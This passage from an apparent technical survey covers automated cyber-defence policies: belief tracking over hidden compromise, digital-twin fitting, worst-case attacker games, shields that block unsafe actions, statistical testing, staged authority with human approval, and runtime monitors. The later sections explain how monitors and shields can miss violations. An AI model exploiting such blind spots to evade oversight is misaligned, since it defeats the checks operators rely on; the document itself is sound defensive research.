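A defender can act sensibly without knowing which hosts are compromised. If it has a probability of compromise for each host and a stated loss for each outcome, it can calculate the expected loss of every action, even when nobody reports the actual loss. It can also follow fixed limits on its own actions and check that it stayed within them without any record of losses.

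### Acting on a probability of compromise

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden. After each action the defender receives an observation, such as an alert or silence. The model has three main parts:

- $f(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$;
- $z(o \mid s)$, the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$;
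- $c(s,a)$, the loss from action $a$ in state $s$.

The designer writes down the losses in advance, so the defender never needs to observe one. It keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen and done, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{z(o \mid s')\sum_s f(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} z(o \mid s'')\sum_s f(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The inner sum predicts the next state, and $z$ weights each possibility by how well it explains the new observation.

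In the running example, each day stands alone, so only the observation matters. The belief that a host is compromised starts at 2%. An alert has a probability of 0.2 on a compromised host and 0.01 on a clean one, which gives

$$\text{alert: } \frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.29 \qquad \text{silence: } \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.99} \approx 0.016$$

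Waiting has an expected loss of $20b$ and isolating has a loss of 1, so isolating has the lower expected loss when $b$ is above 5%. The defender should therefore isolate a host that raises an alert and leave a quiet one running. On these figures, leaving all the quiet hosts running is the right decision even though 160 of them are compromised and the calculation doesn't identify which.

Each alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 20, and each day without an alert multiplies them by about 0.81. If the host stays in the same condition and the defender leaves it running, a second alert raises the belief that the host is compromised from 29% to 89%. After a single alert, the belief takes ten days without another alert to fall below 5%.

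Intruders can also arrive during that time. Suppose a freshly rebuilt host has a 2% chance of a new intrusion each day, and intruders stay once they are in. The belief then passes 5% on the fifth day without an alert, because each day's risk of intrusion raises it more than the lack of an alert lowers it. Under the 5% rule, the defender would act on this host even though it had never raised an alert.

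*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes sensors in the same way, by their probabilities of missing an attack and of raising a false alarm. A disk scan is another observation with smaller error probabilities. If a scan finds 90% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of clean hosts, a positive result raises the probability that a quiet host has an intruder from 1.6% to about 60%, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.2%.

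### Fitting the model to a copy of the network

The difficulty is finding the probabilities. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis, estimates them from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the company's network. The method has five steps:

1. Copy the hosts, switches and connections, including realistic delays and lost packets.
2. Run programs that imitate customers, and others that carry out attacks such as network scans, password guessing and known exploits.
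3. Record alerts and other measurements at regular intervals, for example every 30 seconds, and fit the model's probabilities to them.
4. Compute a policy by simulating the fitted model, which takes milliseconds per run. The twin runs real commands and is too slow for this step.
5. Test the policy on the twin, and revise the model if the policy does badly.

The designer starts each attack, so the data can be labeled with the exact times the network was under attack. Data from a live network lack these labels.

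In the simplest case that Hammar studies, customers and attackers enter through the same gateway. Blocking the gateway keeps the attacker out but also stops the service, so the defender has to decide when to act. Hammar proves that the best policy has a threshold form, like the 5% rule above, so the learner only has to estimate a few thresholds instead of learning a separate decision for every possible belief. On a twin with 31 servers, the resulting policy outperformed current reinforcement learning methods and methods that look for sudden changes in the data.

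Choosing which action to take is harder. With 64 servers, each either clean or compromised, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible states. Hammar splits this problem into smaller ones, proves that their solutions combine into an optimal solution in the model, and again finds threshold policies. On a digital twin with 64 servers, this approach outperformed a current reinforcement learning algorithm.

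These tests are more realistic than those in most cyber gyms because the services, attacks and alerts come from real software. But the twin provides both the data for the model and the final test, and the attacks come from a fixed list. The results are good evidence that the fitting and planning work, but they don't measure how closely a twin matches a live network, and "optimal" in the thesis title means optimal for the fitted model.

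Later work applies the same framework to other networks and losses. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) covers operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The defender must infer the attacker's progress from network measurements. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) measures loss as the time needed to carry out each response. A company can time its own work, so this loss is much easier to observe than damage. However, the loss reaches zero only when the system has recovered, and recovery is part of the hidden state.

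*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) infers the sequence of attacks that caused an incident and checks it on a digital twin. It treats each component's recovery as independent of the others to keep the belief manageable. For ten components with six stages each, the belief then needs only 60 probabilities, six per component, instead of about 60 million joint probabilities. The independence assumption may fail if an intruder on one machine can reinfect another.

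### When the model is wrong

A decision based on a threshold can stay the same despite quite large errors in the model. The red-team exercise described earlier put the detection probability between about 0.11 and 0.33. As the detection probability increases across that range, the belief after an alert rises from 18% to 40%, and the belief after silence falls from 1.8% to 1.4%. The 5% rule therefore leads to the same decisions throughout. With the original alert rates, it would also lead to the same decisions for any starting probability between about 0.3% and 6%.

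Errors in the model become more serious when the defender combines evidence over many days. Suppose a skilled intruder triggers an alert on only 2% of days, not the 20% that the model assumes. Ten silent days should then divide the odds of compromise by about 1.1, but the defender divides them by 8.4 and grows more certain that the host is clean the longer the intruder stays quiet. Repeated false alarms cause the opposite error. If a faulty backup job triggers the same alert every night, the defender counts each alert as new evidence and soon becomes almost certain that a clean host is compromised.

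The defender may not be able to tell from alerts alone that the model is wrong. The running example produces 138 alerts in 10,000 checks. A network with 4% of hosts compromised and an alert probability of 0.105 would also produce 138, but with 358 silent intrusions instead of 160. The defender needs attacks on a twin, red-team exercises or random inspections to tell these networks apart.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds belief tracking to language models that plan, states that if the model of the environment comes from data, the guarantees apply to the real environment only as far as the model matches it. If the model is simply wrong, no guarantee holds. The paper suggests treating the uncertain probabilities as part of the hidden state. For example, the defender could keep a belief about whether an intruder is the noisy or the quiet kind. Exact updates are then practical only for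 a limited number of candidate models or for certain convenient mathematical forms.

Hammar develops a similar idea, called conjectural online learning, for cases where the true model may not be among the candidates. The defender and the attacker each assign probabilities to several possible models and update them from what they observe. Each improves its strategy by rollout, simulating the near future for each available action and choosing the action with the best result. Hammar proves that the probabilities concentrate on the models that best fit the observations. On a 64-server twin, the method adapted to changing conditions and outperformed the intrusion prevention program Snort on several measures. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) combines rollout with grouping beliefs, which leaves fewer cases to plan for. But a model can fit every observation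 and still be wrong about the damage, as the two networks with 138 alerts show.

### Planning for the worst attacker

A POMDP treats the attacker as part of the environment, with fixed habits. A real attacker may study the defence and change tactics. Hammar therefore also models security response as a game, in which the defender looks for the strategy with the best result against the attacker who is worst for it:

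$$\max_{\pi_D}\,\min_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi_D,\pi_A)\bigr]$$

$\pi_D$ and $\pi_A$ are the defender's and attacker's strategies, and $J$ measures how well the defender does. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The attacker sees the true state and everything the defender sees, so it can work out the defender's belief. That belief depends on the strategy the defender expects from the attacker. For example, if attackers switch to quieter tools when the defender is more suspicious, silence is weaker evidence that a host is clean.

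Hammar defends these assumptions by arguing that a company usually does not know what an attacker wants or can see. Some attackers do want to cause as much harm as possible, as in the NotPetya attack of 2017. That assumption fits espionage less well, because a spy who wants to copy files unnoticed gains nothing from disruption.

Hammar solves the game with fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly learns the best response to how the other has played so far. In one version, the attacker chooses when to start and stop an intrusion, and the defender chooses when to act. The best responses again have thresholds, and play converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the model is right, no attacker can push the expected loss above the value of the game.

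This guarantee requires the defender to be cautious, and the more power the designer assumes the attacker has, the more cautious the defender must be. If the attacker can compromise every host at will, the defender has to isolate every host. In the running example, this gives a total loss of 10,000, the same as pessimism about unseen rewards.

A weaker attacker leads to a less obvious kind of caution. Suppose the attacker can make only 200 intrusions in 10,000 checks but can choose tools that raise an alert with any probability from 0.02 to 0.2. These are the total losses for two policies:

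| Policy | Stealthiest attacker (0.02) | Ordinary attacker (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Isolate every host that raises an alert | 4,022 | 3,338 |

Against the stealthiest attacker, only four of 102 alerts are genuine, so responding to alerts does slightly more harm than good. A defender who plans for the worst case would therefore ignore every alert. Ignoring them saves 22 against the stealthiest attacker but loses 662 against an ordinary one. A designer should calculate both figures before adopting a worst-case policy, and define the worst case using only attackers that the company might really face.

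### Exploring first and setting the objective later

In some companies, the first obstacle is that managers have not agreed on the losses, and they may need months to decide how an hour of downtime compares with a stolen file. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) shows how a learner can start before the managers decide.

The method has two phases. During exploration, the learner receives no rewards and tries to visit states it has seldom seen, to estimate how each action changes the state. In the planning phase, the designer reveals the rewards and costs for the stored runs. The learner can then compute a nearly optimal policy for any weighting of those rewards and costs without exploring again.

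Miryoosefi and Jin adjust these weights in rounds to meet a set of limits. In each round, the learner plans with the current weights, tries the resulting policy once, and changes the weights according to how the policy's totals compare with the limits. This resembles the Lagrangian method, except that every round reuses the stored exploration data. The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all the rounds, so it can satisfy the limits on average even if some of those policies break them.

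Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of exploration runs needed is

$$\frac{\min\{d,S\}\,H^4 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities with limits, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of a run, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With two quantities, 100 states, three actions, ten steps and an error of 0.1, this gives 600 million runs. The rounds of weight adjustment add only about 10,000. The formula is an upper bound, so the true number may be much smaller, but it does suggest doing the exploration in a simulator. Exploration also ignores the limits, which is another reason to keep it off a live network.

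The method lets the learner explore without a reward, but it still needs samples of every reward and cost once planning begins. If four in five losses are missing from those samples, the policy will be as unsafe as any other learned from the same record. The learner must also see the true state throughout. The approach suits a cyber gym, where the designer could explore once and then compare many sets of penalties.

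### How a shield works

A shield checks each action that the learner proposes and blocks those that could lead to a violation of a limit. It needs a model of what can happen, but a basic shield doesn't need a reward. For example, suppose a company has three domain controllers, the servers that check passwords on a Windows network. If all of them are offline, hardly anybody can log in. The designer builds the shield in four steps:

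1. State the limit. At least one controller must be working at all times.
2. Describe what can happen. Any controller can break down, but no more than one is ever broken at a time.
3. Compute which situations keep the limit satisfiable. With two controllers connected, a breakdown still leaves one working. With only one connected, a breakdown leaves none.
4. Block every action that leads out of those situations. The learner may isolate one controller but not a second.

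A rule that blocked only the isolation of the last controller would act too late, because that controller could still break down. In a larger model, a program carries out the third step by working backwards. It starts with the set of states that break the limit and adds any state from which every action might lead to a state already in the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add.

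If all three controllers raise an alert on the same day, the belief calculation gives each a 29% chance of being compromised. The 5% rule would then isolate all three, but the shield allows the defender to isolate only one.

The guarantee depends on the second step. It fails if two controllers can break down together, or if the software reports a controller as connected when it isn't. In the Swedish cyber range described earlier, some of the defenders' commands never ran, so a shield should check the result of each command before relying on it.

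### Shields with less information

The controller example assumes that the state is visible and that the list of possible events is complete. Five methods relax these requirements, or the need for a stated limit, in different ways:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Track every state the system could be in | The limit is never broken | The model contains exactly the transitions that can occur |
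| Plan for a range of probabilities | The chance of breaking the limit stays below a chosen level, with a chosen confidence | Recorded transitions are accurate |
| Learn an estimate of future cost | Expected cost stays below a bound that depends on the error in the estimate | The learner observes costs |
| Apply the cost limit to many sampled models | Expected cost stays within budget throughout training, with high probability | The model's error has a known bound, and a safe starting policy exists |
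| Look for a way back | Every action with a way back to a safe state is safe | Nothing can leave an unsafe state, and the simulator is accurate |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use a shield to handle hidden states. The shield keeps a list of every state the system could be in. After each action and observation, it removes the states that have become impossible and adds those that have become possible. It allows an action only if the action is safe in every state on the list. The method requires knowing which transitions can occur, but not how likely they are.

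The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, so ten states give 1,023 lists and twenty give about a million. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and build a smaller shield for each. They report that this handles environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

This kind of shield shows why "never leave a compromised host running" is an unsuitable limit. In the running example, clean and compromised hosts can both stay silent or raise an alert. No observation removes "compromised" from the list, so the shield would block waiting on every host, every day. Because the shield ignores probabilities, it treats a 1.6% chance of compromise the same as a 29% chance.

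A limit can instead permit a small chance of failure. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate a range for each unknown transition probability, then plan for the worst values in those ranges. Their shield starts with the permitted chance of breaking the limit and divides it among the situations that may follow each action.

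For example, suppose the budget is 5%. One action has a worst-case chance of failure of 4%, even with the safest behaviour afterwards, and another has 8%. The shield allows the first action but not the second on its own. It also allows the learner to choose randomly between them, taking the second a quarter of the time, because $0.25 \times 8\% + 0.75 \times 4\% = 5\%$. As more data arrive, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more.

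The ranges account for chance but not for missed intrusions. As with the Seldonian safety test described earlier, more data may only narrow the ranges around a wrong answer.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) works without a model. The learner estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action and keeps a running budget. If its preferred policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. In one of the paper's examples, a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5. A traditional shield would always block the risky action, whereas this one can allow it half the time.

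The bound on cost during training depends on the accuracy of estimates learned from observed costs. When only a fifth of losses are reported, the estimated loss from leaving a host with an alert running falls from 5.80 to 1.16, so a shield with a budget of 2 would allow the defender to wait. A method called a shield may therefore still need recorded losses to work.

Another way to handle an uncertain model is to draw many possible models and require the policy to stay within its cost budget in all of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is safe with high probability if enough models are drawn for at least one to be close to the truth. If each draw has a probability $q$ of being close enough, the number needed for confidence $1-\delta$ is

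$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-q)}$$

For 95% confidence and $q = 0.01$, that is 299 models. But $q$ shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If each quantity has a one in ten chance of being close enough, two quantities give a $q$ of 0.01, but six give a $q$ of 0.000001, which requires about three million models. Vignola and colleagues, who tested the method on simulated and real robots, find that far fewer are enough in practice. The theory assumes that the state is visible and changes smoothly, so it fits a robot's movement better than a network, where a single stolen password can cause a large, sudden change.

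### A safety label from predictive control

All of these shields require somebody to specify which states are unsafe or how heavily to penalize them. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) instead tests whether an action can be undone. Model predictive control chooses actions by simulating their consequences a short way ahead. Before the learner acts, the method simulates the proposed action and searches for further actions that lead back to the previous state. If it finds them, it allows the action. Otherwise the learner must propose another, and the run stops after too many failures.

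The method assumes that the system cannot leave an unsafe state, as when a robot falls off a ledge. If the system can return to a state known to be safe, it cannot have entered an unsafe one. In practice, the method accepts a return to within a small distance of the safe state, which slightly weakens this proof.

Pflueger and Everett compared the method's verdicts with the correct ones in 300,000 simulated runs of ten steps each, in which a vehicle moved among obstacles. The method gave 264,064 wrong verdicts with a strict tolerance of 0.075 and 27,974 with a tolerance of 0.15. All of them were false alarms, so the method never passed an unsafe action in this test. They warn that a looser tolerance makes the method more likely to pass one.

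In security, a test like this could separate actions that are easy to undo, such as changing a firewall rule, from permanent ones, such as wiping a disk that has no backup. It is a poor test for intrusions. A company can rebuild a compromised host, so the method could label the compromise safe because it is reversible. Theft is permanent, but the method would miss it unless the simulator's description of the state included what the intruder had copied, because the machines could all return to their earlier settings.

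### Which security limits suit a shield

A limit suits a shield if the defender can see whether it holds and can keep it by controlling its own actions. These are some examples:

| Limit | What the shield needs to know | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never isolate the last working domain controller | Which controllers are working | Yes |
| Never delete the only usable backup | Which backups exist and pass a test | Yes |
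| Never cut a host off from the monitoring system | The rules that isolation applies | Yes |
| Restore at most 50 hosts in a run | The number of restores so far | Yes |
| Never leave a compromised host running | Which hosts are compromised | No |
| Never be breached | Every way into the network, including unknown flaws | No |

Silva's defenders used a simple shield of this kind, blocking any action whose budget had run out. The monitoring limit would have caught the fault in the Swedish cyber range, where isolating a machine also stopped its reports.

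The goal "never be breached" does not work as a fixed limit because a breach depends as much on the intruder's choices as on the defender's, and the defender may not see it happen. A company can turn part of the goal into rules about its own actions, such as never opening the customer database to the internet. A shield can enforce that rule perfectly, but an intruder may still reach the database through an employee's laptop.

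Even a suitable limit can help an intruder. If two of the three domain controllers are compromised, the shield prevents the defender from isolating both, and an intruder who knows this can aim to control two. The company could keep a clean spare controller ready to connect, or allow a named person to override the shield. An override removes the guarantee while it is in use, so the designer should decide in advance who may use it and when.

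## Testing a policy when failures are seldom seen

Before a company lets a trained policy act on its network, someone must decide whether the policy is good enough. Often the evidence is a run of test episodes in which nothing went wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, even when every failure is visible.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $q$ of episodes and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 1%, the company needs a record so long that a policy failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

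$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 clean episodes. If each failure produces a report only with probability $p$, an episode shows a failure with probability $pq$. At $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.01$ this is 0.002, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998} \approx 1{,}496.4$$

and the company needs 1,497 episodes, about five times as many. With only 299 it could claim no more than a failure rate below 5%. For small rates, $n$ is roughly $3/(pq)$.

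The test also rejects some good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the allowed maximum. A company can allow for one visible failure by planning 473 episodes from the start. But if it plans 299, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, the chance of accepting a policy with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

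This assumes that the company knows $p$. The earlier red-team exercise estimated it at between about 0.11 and 0.33, so the test needs about 2,700 episodes at the low end of that range and 910 at the high end. Suppose the company guesses 0.2, runs 1,497 episodes and sees no failures. If $p$ is actually 0.11, the test shows only that the failure rate is below 1.8%, and if $p$ is 0.02, only that it is below 10%. Using the low end of the range is safer, but there is still a 2.5% chance that $p$ lies below it, so the overall confidence is at least 92.5% and may fall short of 95%. The company should also measure $p$ under the new policy, since a policy that investigates less will lower it.

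An attacker who adapts makes the problem worse. Suppose one in 200 variants of an attack gets past the policy, and the test picks variants at random. The policy then fails in 0.5% of episodes and has a 22% chance of passing all 299. After release, an attacker who discovers that variant can keep using it and succeed almost every time. More random episodes would not protect the company from this. The company would do better to give a red team access to the policy and time to search for its weak points.

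### Planting attacks with a known outcome

If testers launch the attacks themselves, they can record the outcomes directly and don't have to estimate $p$. They can do this in a cyber range or, with permission, on parts of the live network. Before the test, they should write down what counts as a failure (disruption as well as damage), how many episodes they will run and which results would lead them to reject the policy. They should record each attack's outcome from the attacker's side, because the defender's logs may have the same gaps that made the test necessary.

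Attacks should start at random times. In many cyber gyms the attack starts at the first step, so a policy can do well by acting immediately, whatever it observes. Similarly, analysts who know that an exercise takes place on Tuesday will look harder that day, so the measured detection rate will overstate how well they detect attacks during the rest of the week. Some episodes should contain no attack, since a policy that isolates every host would pass a test consisting only of attacks.

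When the results are in, the testers should report the worst episodes beside the average. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L \mid L \ge v_\alpha\bigr]$$

Here $L$ is the loss in an episode and $v_\alpha$ is the loss at which the worst fraction of episodes begins. Suppose a policy has a loss of 1 in 95 episodes and losses of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 in the other five. Its average loss is 3.45 and its CVaR at 5% is 50. A second policy with a loss of 4 in every episode has a slightly worse average but a CVaR of only 4, and most companies would prefer it.

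CVaR is accurate only if the losses are recorded accurately. If only one of the five bad episodes is detected and the log gives the others a loss of 1, the CVaR falls from 50 to about 11 on average. CVaR is also estimated from few episodes. Bates and colleagues used the worst 5% of results from 1,000 test episodes per policy, which is 50 episodes. In a test of 299 episodes, the worst 5% would be 15.

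The company should then repeat the training from different random starting points, as Bates and colleagues did. They average each run's reward over the last fifth of training and standardise these averages so that rewards on different scales are comparable. They then measure the variation between runs by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the runs. For a company with one scale of losses, the range in original units is more useful, because standardising a set of runs by its own spread hides how large that spread is.

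If policies trained by the same method get widely different results, the method is unreliable, even if one of the policies looks excellent. Picking the policy with the best results also weakens the test. If 25 policies each fail in 1% of episodes, each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 72% if the tests are independent. Testers should choose a policy and then test it again on new attacks.

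Tests with planted attacks don't measure how a policy handles attacks that nobody thought to plant. Suppose a test covers the techniques used in 80% of real intrusions and shows a failure rate below 1%. If the company assumes nothing about the other 20%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 20.8%. The 80% figure also counts only intrusions that somebody discovered. The test gives weaker evidence about each technique than about all of them together. Thirty clean episodes for each of ten techniques show only that the failure rate for any one of them is below about 9.5%.

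Testers can roughly estimate how the policy handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving some techniques out of training and planting them only in the test, but the testers still know about these attacks. In this procedure, only random inspections of the live network might find an intruder using a technique that nobody has listed.

### Estimating performance from old logs

A company with years of logs may hope to evaluate a new policy without running it. Importance sampling, described earlier, does this by weighting each recorded result by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

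Suppose the old policy isolates 90% of hosts that raise an alert, chosen at random, and waits on the other 10%. The new policy would wait on half of them. Each recorded wait gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each recorded isolation a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. In the running example, isolating has a loss of 1 and waiting on such a host has an average loss of 5.80. The table shows the average estimate for each policy when all, a fifth or a tenth of the losses from waiting reach the logs:

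| | All recorded | One in five | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy (waits on 10%) | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| New policy (waits on 50%) | 3.40 | 1.08 | 0.79 |

With complete logs, the method correctly finds that the new policy is more than twice as harmful as the old one. When the logs record only one loss in five, the estimated difference almost disappears, and when they record one in ten, the new policy appears to be better.

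The method also fails if the old policy never tried an action that the new policy takes. Suppose the old policy isolated every host that raised an alert, while the new one isolates each with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits. The logs then contain no waits to reweight. If each isolation has a loss of 1, ordinary importance sampling gives it a weight of 0.5 and estimates the new policy's loss as 0.5, which treats waiting as harmless. The weighted variant gives a loss of 1, which is also wrong. A model of the losses could supply a guess for waiting, but the logs can't be used to check it.

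A company that wants to use its logs to evaluate future policies should let the current policy make a small share of its low-risk choices at random, and log the probability of each choice. Even so, logs with missing losses are better for ruling out bad policies than for approving good ones.

### Giving the policy authority in stages

At first, the policy can only advise analysts, who make every decision. This reveals strange recommendations at little risk, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the analysts had followed the advice they rejected. In the next stage, the policy can take reversible actions on a small, randomly chosen group of hosts. Random inspections at the same rate inside and outside the group then give a fair comparison, as long as intruders do not spread between the two. The company can extend the policy's authority as clean inspections accumulate, and should go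 back a stage if a monitor raises an alarm.

Irreversible actions, such as wiping a disk that has no backup, should need a person's approval at every stage. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about controlling robots, describes a check that can allow an action, modify it, deny it or escalate it to someone else. If a defender tries to wipe a disk, the check might have it cut the host off from the network instead while it waits for an answer. Approval requests should be few, because people who receive a hundred a day will probably stop reading them.

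An approval rule usually covers only what the policy does, but waiting can also cause irreversible harm by letting an intruder steal data. The company could therefore escalate a decision to wait when the estimated probability of compromise is high.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* also treats detection as random, with each check missing a violation with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the monitor's sensitivity. A violation that persists can be checked repeatedly, so with $s = 0.2$, ten independent checks would find 89% of such violations. Repeated checks would not help if the sensor cannot detect the intruder's method.

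The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that monitoring a policy during use scales better than proving it safe beforehand, but gives weaker guarantees. Some monitors react only to what has already happened, while others predict a violation and can stop the policy in time for a person to step in. Stopping a robot arm is often safe, but a network defender that stops leaves any intruder free to continue, so the company needs an older defence ready to take over.

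### Monitors that people can check at any time

Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the result. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 20 independent days, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Anytime-valid monitors avoid this problem by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by a factor whose average is at most 1 as long as the policy stays within its limit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$.

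Suppose a company inspects quiet hosts at random and wants an alarm if more than 2% are compromised. It multiplies the score by 3 for each compromised host and by 0.959 for each clean one. At exactly 2%, the average factor is $0.02 \times 3 + 0.98 \times 0.959 \approx 1$, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if someone checks it after every inspection. If the true rate is 6%, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.027 per inspection on average and reaches $\ln 20$ after roughly 112 inspections, or a little over two days at the 49 inspections a day in the earlier example.

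The calculation assumes that the rate is 6% from the start. If the rate rises to 6% only after a long good period, the score will have shrunk to almost nothing and would take far too long to recover. One solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This changes the guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. The designer can instead limit the chance of a false alarm within a given number of inspections.

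The inspections must also find the intruders. If they miss four in five, a true rate of 6% appears as 1.2%. That is below the limit, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Its false-alarm guarantee still holds, but it has almost no power to detect the problem.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies how a limited number of inspections delays an alarm. If the budget allows a fraction $b$ of cases to be inspected while the system is healthy, and only past inspections determine when the next one takes place, the worst-case delay is at least about

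$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}$$

Here $A$ is larger when the designer demands fewer false alarms, and $h(r)$ measures how far the new harm rate $r$ is above the limit. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, and the second is the wait for the next inspection. With one inspection per 100 cases, a change that happens just after an inspection goes unexamined for 99 cases.

A monitor can avoid this wait if the harmful change also alters something it can observe without an inspection, such as network traffic. A change in what it observes triggers inspections, but only their results can raise the alarm, because inputs can change without harm. In Cao's test of a model that predicts income, the inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from the original Californian data by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South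 Dakota. But a harmless change can make the monitor request inspections for nearly every case, and the monitor has no advantage if an intruder leaves traffic unchanged. The result is a recent proof by a single author, with experiments on synthetic data and two survey-based tasks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with predicted labels for many uninspected cases to estimate the harm rate. Its method raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower bound on that rate exceeds the normal rate by more than a set tolerance. In a network, an existing detector could supply the predictions and analysts the true labels. The analysts would still have to inspect hosts without alerts as well as those with them, to correct for what the detector misses.

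### Monitoring the model behind a policy

The belief calculations and shields in the previous section depend on a model, so another approach is to test whether the model still fits. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests models that give a range for each probability. In its main example, a walk along 13 cells, the model gives an intended move a 65% to 85% chance of success. A wind that the model omits raises the actual chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left.

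How quickly a monitor notices the wind depends on what information it uses:

- A monitor that learns about each cell and direction separately takes about 2,100 steps.
- A monitor that looks only at how probable the model considered each outcome takes about 1,200 steps.
- A monitor that uses the walker's position takes about 350 steps, compared with about 130 for one that knows the true probabilities.

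When the walker chooses left and right equally often, the model's errors cancel out, and the second monitor cannot detect the wind. A company that pools data from all its hosts could miss a problem in the same way if laptops became riskier while servers became safer.

Kurečka and colleagues propose a method that runs 300 scoring rules with different settings and averages their scores, so a rule that suits the problem soon dominates the average. They compared it with two earlier monitors in 925 cases across 23 simulated environments. The new method missed 5.0% of the runs in which a monitor with access to the truth raised an alarm, while the earlier monitors missed 15.8% and 21.5%. False alarms stayed below 5% in every case where the model was correct.

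The framework allows for hidden states, because the monitor can test predictions about whatever is visible. But the monitor cannot detect errors that leave the visible data unchanged. For example, a monitor that tests only the expected number of alerts could not distinguish the two networks with 138 alerts in the previous section.

Other monitors test a safety certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state and proves a limit on risk if its average never rises. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tried this on a robot arm with faults such as a rotated command or an outside force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted area in 83 of 180 runs (46%). When the arm was stopped at the alarm, it left the area in 19 runs (11%). The share of completed tasks, already very low, fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. Most of the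 missed exits happened within 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

Cao and colleagues obtained these results with an alarm threshold that starts low to catch problems early. At this setting, their bound on the chance of a false alarm is about 27% per run, although no fault-free run raised one. With the standard threshold, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the arm left the area in 22% of runs. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean danger. In one of their other systems, 47% of runs raised an alarm because the certificate was wrong, but none became unsafe.

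The absence of an alarm is even harder to interpret. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) weakened a controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. Each of their three monitors raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run. By their bound, halving the size of a violation quadruples the number of observations that guarantee a given chance of detection. When a certificate failed only in some places, giving more weight to evidence from similar states raised the share of runs with an alarm from about 30% to 84% across 18 control settings.

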